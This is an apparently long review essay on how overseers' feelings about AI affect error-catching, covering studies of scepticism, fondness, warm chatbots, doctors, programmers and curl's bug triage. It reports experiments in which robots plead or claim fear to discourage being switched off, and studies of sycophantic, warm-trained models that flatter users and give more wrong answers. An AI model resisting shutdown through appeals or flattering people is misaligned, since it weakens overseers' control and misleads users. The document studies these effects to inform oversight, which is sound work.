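| Neutral | 16 | 30 of 64 | 47% |
| Sad | 16 | 42 of 64 | 66% |

Sad students were significantly more accurate than angry ones and were the only group to beat chance. Angry students said they relied more on how the speakers behaved, and sad students more on what the speakers said. Each student judged only four interviews, so one lucky guess changed a score by 25 percentage points. Neither the angry nor the sad group differed significantly from the neutral one, so we can't tell whether anger did harm or merely failed to help. Hostility toward AI probably resembles anger more than sadness. If so, the research on sad moods gives little reason to expect hostile overseers to do better.

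Being suspicious also differs from being in a bad mood. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, participants judged a speaker's honesty after researchers set up a context of distrust, trust or neither. The context made no significant difference to their mood or confidence, and the distrust and trust groups reported almost the same mood. We therefore can't infer from experiments with sad films what happens when people are told to be on their guard.

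### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau tested such an instruction with an AI. They ran four experiments with 131 people, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online. In two experiments, participants sorted geometric forms into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they decided whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Participants first did the task alone, then returned on another day to classify 216 pictures with advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% in three middle blocks, then recovered to 90%.

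Before the second session, the researchers told every participant that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. They told one randomly chosen group to use its advice. They told the other group that some errors would be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The table pools the answers from all four experiments. The last three rows are calculated from the published counts. As in the background section, d′ and c count rejecting wrong advice as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false flag.

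| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Correct advice rejected | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| d′ | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| c | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| Correct answers overall | 79.4% | 79.2% |

The instruction made people very slightly more willing to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong, and barely changed their ability to tell the difference. Both groups were still reluctant to overrule the AI. They also did no better than if they had accepted all the advice, which was right 79.7% of the time.

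In their own analysis, Peters and Scharlau instead use d′ to measure how well participants told the two kinds of picture apart, and compare the session with advice to the session without it. The average gain was 0.89 with the neutral instruction and 0.85 with the sceptical one. When the advice was correct, the sceptical group benefited from it by 0.13 less, a statistically credible difference. When the advice was wrong, it harmed the sceptical group by 0.07 less, but that difference could easily be zero. Peters and Scharlau write in the abstract that the sceptical instruction worsened performance, but in the discussion they more cautiously describe no change with a small tendency to worsen, which fits the numbers better. Only one of the four experiments, with geometric forms in the laboratory, showed a benefit from the sceptical instruction.

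The sceptical instruction may not have helped because it was quite similar to the neutral one, which also mentioned errors, and because participants heard their instruction only once before judging 216 pictures. The sceptical group reported only slightly less trust and slightly more distrust than the neutral group, and neither difference was clear. The experiment therefore doesn't show that distrust is useless. A warning that stays on screen might work better.

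Participants may also have lacked the skill to act on their suspicion. Working alone, they had an average d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers with a neutral cut-off. Someone who can barely tell a real face from a generated one will not become much better at it when a researcher asks her to be careful, because she may not know what to look for. Peters and Scharlau suggest that distrust might be more helpful to experts.

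The phase of bad advice had a lasting effect on people's reported trust and distrust, but not on their performance. Trust and distrust barely moved when accuracy first dropped, to 75%, but they shifted once it fell further and did not return to their earlier levels when the advice improved. Performance recovered, with a d′ of about 2.0 both before and after the bad phase. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the shift. Its results section and conclusion report that trust fell and distrust rose, while its abstract and the signs of the printed coefficients indicate the opposite. A fall in trust is much more plausible after a run of bad advice, but the contradiction makes this part of the study hard to use.

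The study also shows why correlations can mislead about whether distrust protects people from an AI's errors. Participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) and gained less from correct advice (−0.26), but giving a randomly chosen group the sceptical instruction barely protected them from wrong advice. The instruction may have been too weak to create the kind of distrust that helps. Or noticing bad advice may have caused the distrust, as it may have in the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues.

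Noticing that something is off might be of limited use. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) looked in people's visual attention for signs of "healthy distrust", roughly the wariness people should have when an AI's output is wrong or looks as if it might be. Participants saw correct and incorrect classifications from a mock AI and judged which of two visual events came first. From these judgments, the researchers estimated participants' attentional capacity, roughly how fast they took in visual information.

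Capacity was lower after wrong classifications than after correct ones, so the errors had some effect on how people processed what they saw. But Peters and colleagues found no sign that this helped participants judge the classifications afterwards. How people divided their attention depended on how hard the picture was to categorise, not on whether the AI had classified it correctly.

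## What happens when overseers grow fond of an AI?

People who work with the same robot or chatbot for months can come to care about it. This attachment might make them notice fewer of the system's errors, or excuse the errors they do notice, as people do with friends. They might also recognize that something is wrong but put off correcting it, reporting it or switching the system off.

These effects would look different in an experiment. Noticing fewer errors would lower a reviewer's d′, and excusing them would raise her criterion. Hesitation might not affect either measure, because a reviewer can mark an output as wrong on a questionnaire and still be unwilling to act against the system that produced it.

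Researchers have tested hesitation most directly, in small experiments with robots. The evidence on noticing and excusing comes mainly from people who had just met a friendly chatbot, not from people who had grown attached to one.

### Bomb-disposal robots

Some of the best-known evidence that people bond with machines at work comes from the military. For a doctoral study completed in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel who used remote-controlled robots to inspect and disarm explosives. They were clear that the robots were tools, but some named their robots, felt angry or sad when an explosion destroyed one, and talked about holding funerals for them.

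The operators told Carpenter that these feelings didn't affect their work. She was less sure, and suggested that someone might hesitate to send a favourite robot into danger. Interviews can't settle this, because an operator may not know that he hesitated, and if he does know, he has good reasons not to mention it. The robots also made few decisions of their own, so we can learn from the interviews how willing people were to risk a machine, but very little about how well they could spot its mistakes.

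In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Sangseok You and Lionel Robert studied 57 teams, each with two people and two robots, and found that teams with a stronger emotional attachment to their robots performed better. This result gives the most support to the view that fondness is harmless or even useful, but performance meant completing a shared task, which a team can do well without ever having to catch a robot's error. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because people may grow fond of robots that help them succeed.

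### Following a robot through smoke

People can rely far too much on a robot they have just met. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a room for what seemed to be an ordinary study. They then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the participant had to choose between following the robot and leaving by another route. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier.

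The researchers then tried to make the robot less convincing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that people stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some participants went where it pointed, in some cases toward a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

This doesn't show that people forgive robots they have grown fond of, because the researchers didn't measure attachment and a few minutes is hardly long enough to form a bond. They suggested that participants may have known they weren't in real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought that following it was part of the experiment. The emergency seems to have mattered too. Computerworld's *people trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* (2016) reports that in other experiments without an emergency, participants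 did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

Eight years later, one of the researchers, Alan Wagner, was still reporting that people tend to overtrust robots during evacuations, in the abstract of his talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024). This matters for oversight because a person under pressure may still follow a machine they have seen fail, even if they feel no affection for it, so if a fond overseer does the same, her fondness may not be the reason.

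### Switching off a robot

Experiments on switching robots off are closer to what an overseer has to do. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with a teammate called iCat, a small robot with an expressive face. The robot gave some participants clever suggestions and others poor ones. It also either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

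The researchers had told participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the robot immediately began to plead. Participants had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it stopped. All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but they took longer when it was clever and polite.

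Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether a robot's plea makes people less willing to switch it off. In the study, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a humanoid robot called Nao. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, claiming for instance to have eaten a pizza as big as itself, while with others it stuck to the task. A voice over the loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot objected with about half of them, saying that it was scared, and stayed silent with the rest.

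Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with only 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. This is the clearest evidence that people may decline to intervene. The table shows how long the others took in both experiments.

| Experiment | Robot's behaviour | Average hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Clever and polite | 34.5 seconds |
| | Clever and pushy | 15.3 seconds |
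| | Poor player, polite | 17.7 seconds |
| | Poor player, pushy | 11.8 seconds |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Chatty, objected | 6.2 seconds |
| | Chatty, silent | 5.1 seconds |
| | Task-focused, objected | 14.4 seconds |
| | Task-focused, silent | 4.3 seconds |

Friendliness had opposite effects in the two experiments. People hesitated longer over the polite robot in the earlier one, but in the later one, people who heard an objection hesitated less than half as long if the robot had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that a sudden display of fear was more puzzling from a robot that had shown no feelings before.

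There may be more mundane reasons for the difference. The 2007 times run from the instruction until the dial reached "off", so they include time spent listening to the robot plead. The 2018 times start after the objection and end when the person first pressed the button. They also exclude everyone who refused, presumably the most reluctant people. The groups were also small. The 34.5-second average comes from eight people whose times varied widely, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with their results. The later study extends the earlier one but does not replicate its finding about a pleasant manner.

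Horstmann and colleagues also asked participants how likeable the robot was. People found the chatty robot more likeable, and those who liked it more reported slightly more stress afterwards. But liking did not explain how long they hesitated. They seem to have held back because of the plea. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Other reasons included curiosity about what it would do next and fear of doing something wrong.

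The objection had little effect on how long people with negative attitudes toward robots hesitated. In the paper's regression, it added only about one second for people whose attitudes were one standard deviation more negative than average, compared with about nine seconds for those one standard deviation less negative. Hostility may therefore protect an overseer against a machine's appeals for sympathy, even if it doesn't help her spot errors. However, this result covers only people who went on to press the button, so we can't tell whether hostile people were also less likely to refuse.

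Instructions probably affect what overseers do more than any of these feelings. When Bartneck and colleagues told participants to switch a robot off, everyone obeyed. When Horstmann and colleagues gave participants a choice, 30% of those who heard the robot object refused to switch it off. The studies also used different robots and procedures, but an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe fits the same pattern. It repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, and every participant followed orders to raise the electric shocks to the maximum, although they showed compassion for the robot. An overseer with a clear rule about when to shut a system down may hesitate less than one who has to decide for herself.

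### Friendly chatbots and wrong answers

Developers can make a chatbot sound like a friend, and there is plenty of evidence that this raises trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features, and another in which seeing a robot as humanlike was among the strongest predictors of trusting and obeying it. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbot personalities, participants described the chatbot as warm and emotionally intelligent, and some treated it as a companion. The paper concludes that a humanlike manner increases engagement and trust but also encourages misplaced trust. Some participants, though, preferred a rougher style because it reminded them more of their friends.

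*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether the extra trust makes people worse at catching errors. In the study, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

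Half of the experiment's design involved changing the chatbot's tone. The researchers produced neutral answers, then had them rewritten with emotional language and emojis. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. The factual content stayed the same, so any difference in how people responded came from the tone.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of giving the same answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030). When it was right, the odds were 1.9 times as high, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The warm manner seems to have made people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them. In signal detection terms, that looks like a higher criterion, with no sign of a lower d′, although Yazan and colleagues did not calculate either.

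People with the warm chatbot were about as likely as the others to look at outside sources, so less checking doesn't seem to explain why they accepted more wrong answers. They may have excused the chatbot by letting answers they doubted pass, or they may have found the same evidence less persuasive. The experiment can't show which. Yazan and colleagues also mention earlier work in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more humanlike, which is the most direct support here for the idea that people make excuses for machines.

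The chatbot's warmth affected how often people agreed with it, but people using the warm version gave the right answer about as often as those using the neutral one, even when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement can change without accuracy changing because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Agreement matters more for an overseer, since flagging an error is useful even if she doesn't know the right answer.

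The paper overstates warmth's influence by calling it "critical". The result for wrong answers comes from one of many tests, and the effect on agreement was not significant when the analysis covered all six answers. Participants' general trust in chatbots was a more reliable predictor. People who trusted chatbots more accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and were much less likely to look anything up on an ordinary website. But the researchers asked about trust after the task, so participants' experience with this chatbot may have influenced how much trust they reported.

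The average session lasted about 20 minutes, and participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.7 for the other. A stronger contrast in warmth, or months of use, could produce a larger effect, or a smaller one if people stop noticing the emojis or learn that a cheerful answer can be wrong.

### When a warm manner brings more errors

Yazan and colleagues kept the facts the same in both versions, but developers who train a model to be friendly may not manage to do so. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI replies in real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged. They then trained five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models, further on these conversations.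 They compared the warm models with the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals on every set of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 4.9 points on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% of the originals' error rate. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

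The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, with a gap of 11 points when the user stated one. But messages that expressed closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap between warm and original models, and admiration narrowed it to 5.2 points. So an overseer who tells a model she likes it won't necessarily get worse answers.

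To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter replies explained only a little of the difference. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. A company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

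Telling a model to be warm, without training it further, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The models are also old, and companies may now have better ways to make a model friendly without reducing its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues do not argue that a warmer model must be less accurate.

Where it does, the model makes more mistakes and its manner makes people more willing to accept them. We can estimate the combined effect with the reviewers from the background section, who check 1,000 outputs. Suppose warmth raises the number of wrong outputs from 50 to 80, which matches the average relative increase. Suppose it also turns the neutral reviewer into the lenient one, a shift slightly larger than Yazan and colleagues' odds imply.

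| Reviewer | Errors missed with the original model | Errors missed with the warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11 of 50 | 18 of 80 |
| Lenient | 20 of 50 | 32 of 80 |

The number of missed errors nearly triples, from 11 to 32, although the reviewer is still as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Because the warm model makes more errors, flagging breaks even when a miss is as bad as 11.5 false flags, down from 19. The reviewer should therefore be more suspicious of the warm model than of the original, but she tends to be less suspicious. Neither experiment tested both effects together, and the table only shows how they would combine.

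### Flattery

A model can also win people over by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy in advice about personal conflicts. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

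The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI set up to approve or disapprove. Those who got approval were more convinced they had been right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends.

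Participants also liked the flattering AI more. They rated its replies as better, said they were more likely to return to it, and reported 6 to 9% more trust in it. Many described it as objective or fair.

The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people less sure of themselves. More importantly for oversight, nobody was looking for errors. Applying the results to a reviewer means assuming that flattery about a professional decision works like flattery about a quarrel with a flatmate. If it does, the greatest danger may come after she has approved something, because a sycophantic system that she consults about her doubts would tell her she was right, and she might not look again.

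The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and a warm, humanlike tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This seems to conflict with Yazan and colleagues' finding that a warm tone made people accept more wrong answers. But tone may sway people more on an obscure question about elephants than on whether they owe someone an apology. The contrast suggests that an organisation can't deal with sycophancy just by making a system sound less friendly.

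Distrust of AI did little to protect people from the effects of sycophancy. In another experiment, participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted its source less and rated the reply as worse than those who believed it came from a person, but approval swayed both groups equally. In the first experiment, the effect on how right people felt was stronger among those with favourable attitudes toward AI, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy influenced people across a wide range of attitudes and personalities.

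They also point out that companies have little reason to remove a trait that brings customers back. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that a major developer did reverse an update to a chatbot's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. The developer was OpenAI, which reversed the update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI had the opposite problem four months later, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026, when users protested again.

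Attachment probably contributed to that delay, though it's hard to say how much. Some users were angry because the change had disrupted their work or come without warning, which has nothing to do with affection. They also weren't overseers, and OpenAI had not withdrawn the model because of a newly discovered danger. If it had, the company might have kept to its decision.

Still, the episode shows that users' attachment can affect whether a system stays in use even if the people responsible for it feel none. In the robot experiments, the person who had to turn the robot off was the one who hesitated. With a popular chatbot, customers can object to a shutdown, and those responsible have to weigh the customers' anger and the possible loss of their subscriptions against the reasons for turning it off. That would be a more serious problem if the model's manner both attracted those customers and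 made its answers less reliable.

### Could fondness make someone a better monitor?

A person who is fond of a system may spend more time with it and care whether it works properly. She may learn, for example, that it tends to misread handwritten sevens or become vague when it lacks information. When its behaviour changes, she might notice before a stranger would. Someone who dislikes the system may avoid using it and so never learn these tendencies.

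Fondness could make an overseer more willing to report a fault. An operator who cares about a robot has a reason to get a worn joint repaired, whereas one who resents it may be happy to let it break. The net effect probably depends on whether reports lead to repair or replacement, since an overseer who is fond of a system may be reluctant to report a fault that would get it replaced.

The protests over GPT-4o hint that attachment can make users more attentive, since devoted users described small differences in tone between the old model and the new one. But OpenAI had announced the change, so they knew to look for differences. Someone who quickly notices that a chatbot sounds colder may also be no better than anyone else at noticing that its medical advice has become worse.

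The experiments give only indirect support for the idea that fondness helps. In You and Robert's study, the attached teams performed better, but they weren't checking the robots for mistakes. Merritt found that people who liked an automated aid relied on it more at first, but this doesn't show whether they used it well. Yazan and colleagues' study comes closest to testing familiarity. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and frequent users tended to know more about chatbots.

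But frequent users also tended to trust chatbots more, and trust lowered accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. People who knew more about chatbots weren't significantly less likely to accept a wrong answer, but they appear to have been better at finding the right one after rejecting the chatbot's. The questionnaire measured how familiar people were with terms related to AI and chatbots, not how well they knew a particular system's behavior.

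None of these studies separates fondness from familiarity, and familiarity may account for all the benefits. An experiment could separate them by having people monitor the same system for several weeks, with only half of them given a version that has a name and a friendly manner. Researchers could then quietly introduce a new kind of error and compare how soon each group noticed it, whether they reported it, and how willing they were to take the system out of use.

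## What do reports from real review work show?

Most participants in the experiments so far were volunteers with little at stake. Doctors, programmers and software maintainers check AI output as part of their jobs, and their skill, workload and sense of responsibility might affect how well they do it more than their feelings about AI do. Few studies of these reviewers measured their feelings, so we can usually only infer them.

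### Doctors and mistaken readings

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) compared doctors' attitudes toward AI with the errors they caught. They showed 50 general practitioners pictures of ten skin lesions, with details about each patient. The doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the verdict of a fictitious AI and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about two lesions, calling a harmless one malignant and a malignant one harmless. For these two, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% after the doctors saw the verdict. For five everyday lesions where the AI was right, correct diagnoses rose from 74% to 87%.

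By the researchers' measure, only five of the 50 doctors resisted the wrong diagnoses. Those five were more likely to use a dermatoscope (a magnifier for examining skin) regularly and were somewhat more confident in dermatology. The doctors had also answered three questions about their trust in new medical devices, but their answers were at most weakly related to whether they resisted. The resistant doctors did about as well as the others when the AI was right, so they don't seem to have rejected its advice indiscriminately.

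This suggests that knowledge of dermatology protects doctors better than distrust of AI does. But comparing five doctors with 45 could reveal only a very large difference in attitudes, and the participants knew no real patients were involved.

Research on radiologists also suggests that skill affects oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

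*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

Both studies compared readers with different levels of experience. Experienced doctors also tend to trust AI less, so distrust could explain some of their advantage, though the skin-lesion study gives little support for this.

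The AI in these studies was also wrong unusually often, on 20% of the skin lesions and 30% of the mammograms. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues gave six radiologists false AI results for 12 of 90 chest X-rays (13%). Suspicious reviewers have an advantage when the AI errs this often, so distrust might be less useful in a hospital with a good tool. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

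### Drafts that doctors don't use

Some hospitals use software to draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor can edit, send or discard each draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% when better prompts improved the drafts, so at least some of the reluctance was probably about quality rather than aversion to AI.

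*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that drafts often missed clinical context in an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations. A doctor who discards such a draft may be right to do so. The logs don't show how many errors remained in the drafts that doctors sent.

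*Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* reports more directly on how doctors felt about software that wrote up their consultation notes. Their trust in it ranged from complete scepticism to near-complete confidence. Several said that mistrust made them review the notes at length, which used up the time the tool was supposed to save. Distrust may therefore lead to more checking, but the study relied on interviews and did not count the errors that doctors caught.

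One doctor assumed the notes were accurate even for consultations in languages the doctor didn't speak. Suspicion alone would not have let the doctor spot a mistranslation, but it might have led the doctor to call an interpreter.

### Programmers and defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python each oversee an AI coding agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed automatic checks in another two, and code with a "silent" defect, which the checks did not reveal, in the last two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

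The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did something beyond running the required checks, but often it was the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The table shows how far the programmers got with the defects they failed to fix.

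| How far the programmer got | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. People who often used AI agents did no better or worse than others.

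Dissanayake and colleagues didn't measure attitudes toward AI, and being confident in a finished piece of code is different from liking or trusting the agent that wrote it. But there are hints that suspicion can help when people have a reason for it. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the other three. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Some said seeing their results had made them wary, though practice may also have helped.

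This wariness may not last. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is tentative. The result also differs from the emissions-table experiment, where early errors made no meaningful difference.

The study measured oversight by whether the programmer fixed the defect. That measure doesn't show whether wary programmers were better at telling good code from bad or just readier to doubt all of it. Four of every six solutions were wrong, so doubting everything would have worked fairly well.

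Participants also knew that all the code came from an AI. To test whether this changed how carefully they checked it, researchers would have to tell some reviewers that the code came from an AI and others that the same code came from a colleague, as Goulas and colleagues did with school marks.

### Did irritation bury good bug reports?

The curl project maintains a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and a small team decides which reports are real. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, was publicly furious about AI-written reports in 2025. By autumn 2026, in *ignore the slop*, he was defending such reports against people who wanted him to disregard anything made with AI. He describes his feelings in unusual detail on his blog, though no one surveyed the team.

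When maintainers review AI-written reports, accepting a worthless one is a miss, and dismissing one that describes a real flaw is a false flag. We expect hostility to produce false flags.

Stenberg had many reasons to be hostile toward AI-generated reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI "slop" and that only 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. He also complained of the emotional toll. Two months earlier, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he had announced that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop, and said it had never received a valid security report made with AI help.

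Good reports arrived soon afterwards. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for security flaws, reported one that the curl team confirmed. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of over two hundred possible problems, most found with an AI-based code analyser. Stenberg and a colleague worked through the list within a couple of days. The project merged about 50 fixes from it, and Stenberg praised it publicly. He was still angry about the bad reports, and curl stopped paying rewards for security reports at the start of February 2026.

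His irritation didn't stop him from recognising good AI-assisted work. But Rogers's list was a fairly easy test, because Rogers had already sent one accurate report and so had some credibility. A stranger who found a real flaw but described it in a chatbot's prose might have met with less patience. To find out, someone would have to re-examine the reports the team closed.

It was also hard to know which reports involved AI. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, Stenberg said in a talk that he had asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Good AI-assisted reports may have been mistaken for human work more often than bad ones, which would have made AI look even worse than it was.

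The reports improved sharply in March 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share that described real vulnerabilities rose to about 15 or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, although nearly all reports now involved AI. Better tools were probably the main reason. Stenberg credited them and said the project had changed nothing, and people from more than 20 other projects told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. But his project had also ended its rewards, which removed a motive for sending junk.

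Stenberg's opinion of the reports improved with their quality. In November 2026 an Anthropic service that scans code with AI sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team classified five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The service had earlier led to the discovery of a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on someone's computer. A team that refused to read AI-assisted reports would have missed that flaw.

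Other maintainers have been less patient. Walton (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects and had begun to ignore dubious reports or close them without discussion. He blamed the flood of unchecked AI output, though he didn't claim that the reports under discussion were AI-written. Dismissing dubious reports this way saves a lot of time but risks missing real flaws, and Stanley gives no figures on how often that happens.

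Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes a similar change in a developer who assesses 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all of them AI-written. After accepting too many false reports, he set his threshold "WAY higher" and would now rather push back too hard than let another one through. He also pays much more attention when he realises a human is involved. The higher threshold is a shift in criterion, but the uneven attention could make him worse at telling good AI-written reports from bad ones. He isn't hostile to AI in general, since he uses AI agents to help him assess the reports and argues with them until they either support a rejection or convince him that the flaw is real.

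### When checking makes people dislike the AI

The maintainers grew irritated after dealing with bad reports, so reviewing caused at least part of their hostility. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that negative feelings also emerged during a much shorter task. Its workshops involved 12 people experienced in grading psychology or computer science tests. Participants were told that university rules required human oversight, then had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers.

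Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later recognised that this was hopeless because they had less than 15 seconds per answer. People in different groups described feeling frustrated, stressed, bored or useless. One group attributed its bad feelings to being responsible for possible errors, because someone had to be accountable for the grades and the AI couldn't be.

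One participant looked for errors in answers with full marks, where they seemed easiest to find, but felt guilty about taking points from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and had a better experience. The second participant thought that undeserved points did students no harm and that it was somehow wrong to keep lowering their marks. A reviewer like this, with no particular feelings about AI, could be very good at catching harsh grading errors and still let lenient ones stand.

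Not everyone disliked the work. Some were excited about saving time, and one group was satisfied with the AI's marks on one exercise but couldn't understand them on the other. One person felt less lonely and safer in making decisions because the AI shared the responsibility. Sharing responsibility could also weaken a reviewer's reasons to check. When the groups designed their ideal software, one gave the AI a human name and appearance and another gave it a dancing penguin. Tedious oversight may lead people to want an AI they can grow fond of, and Faas and colleagues warn that this could bias overseers' judgement.

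We can't tell from the workshops how much of the frustration the AI caused. Faas and colleagues say there was no direct time pressure, but reviewing 82 answers in 20 minutes would frustrate most people even if a colleague had done the marking. They asked participants about their attitudes toward AI tools beforehand but don't compare those attitudes with how participants felt afterwards, and they didn't count the errors participants caught.

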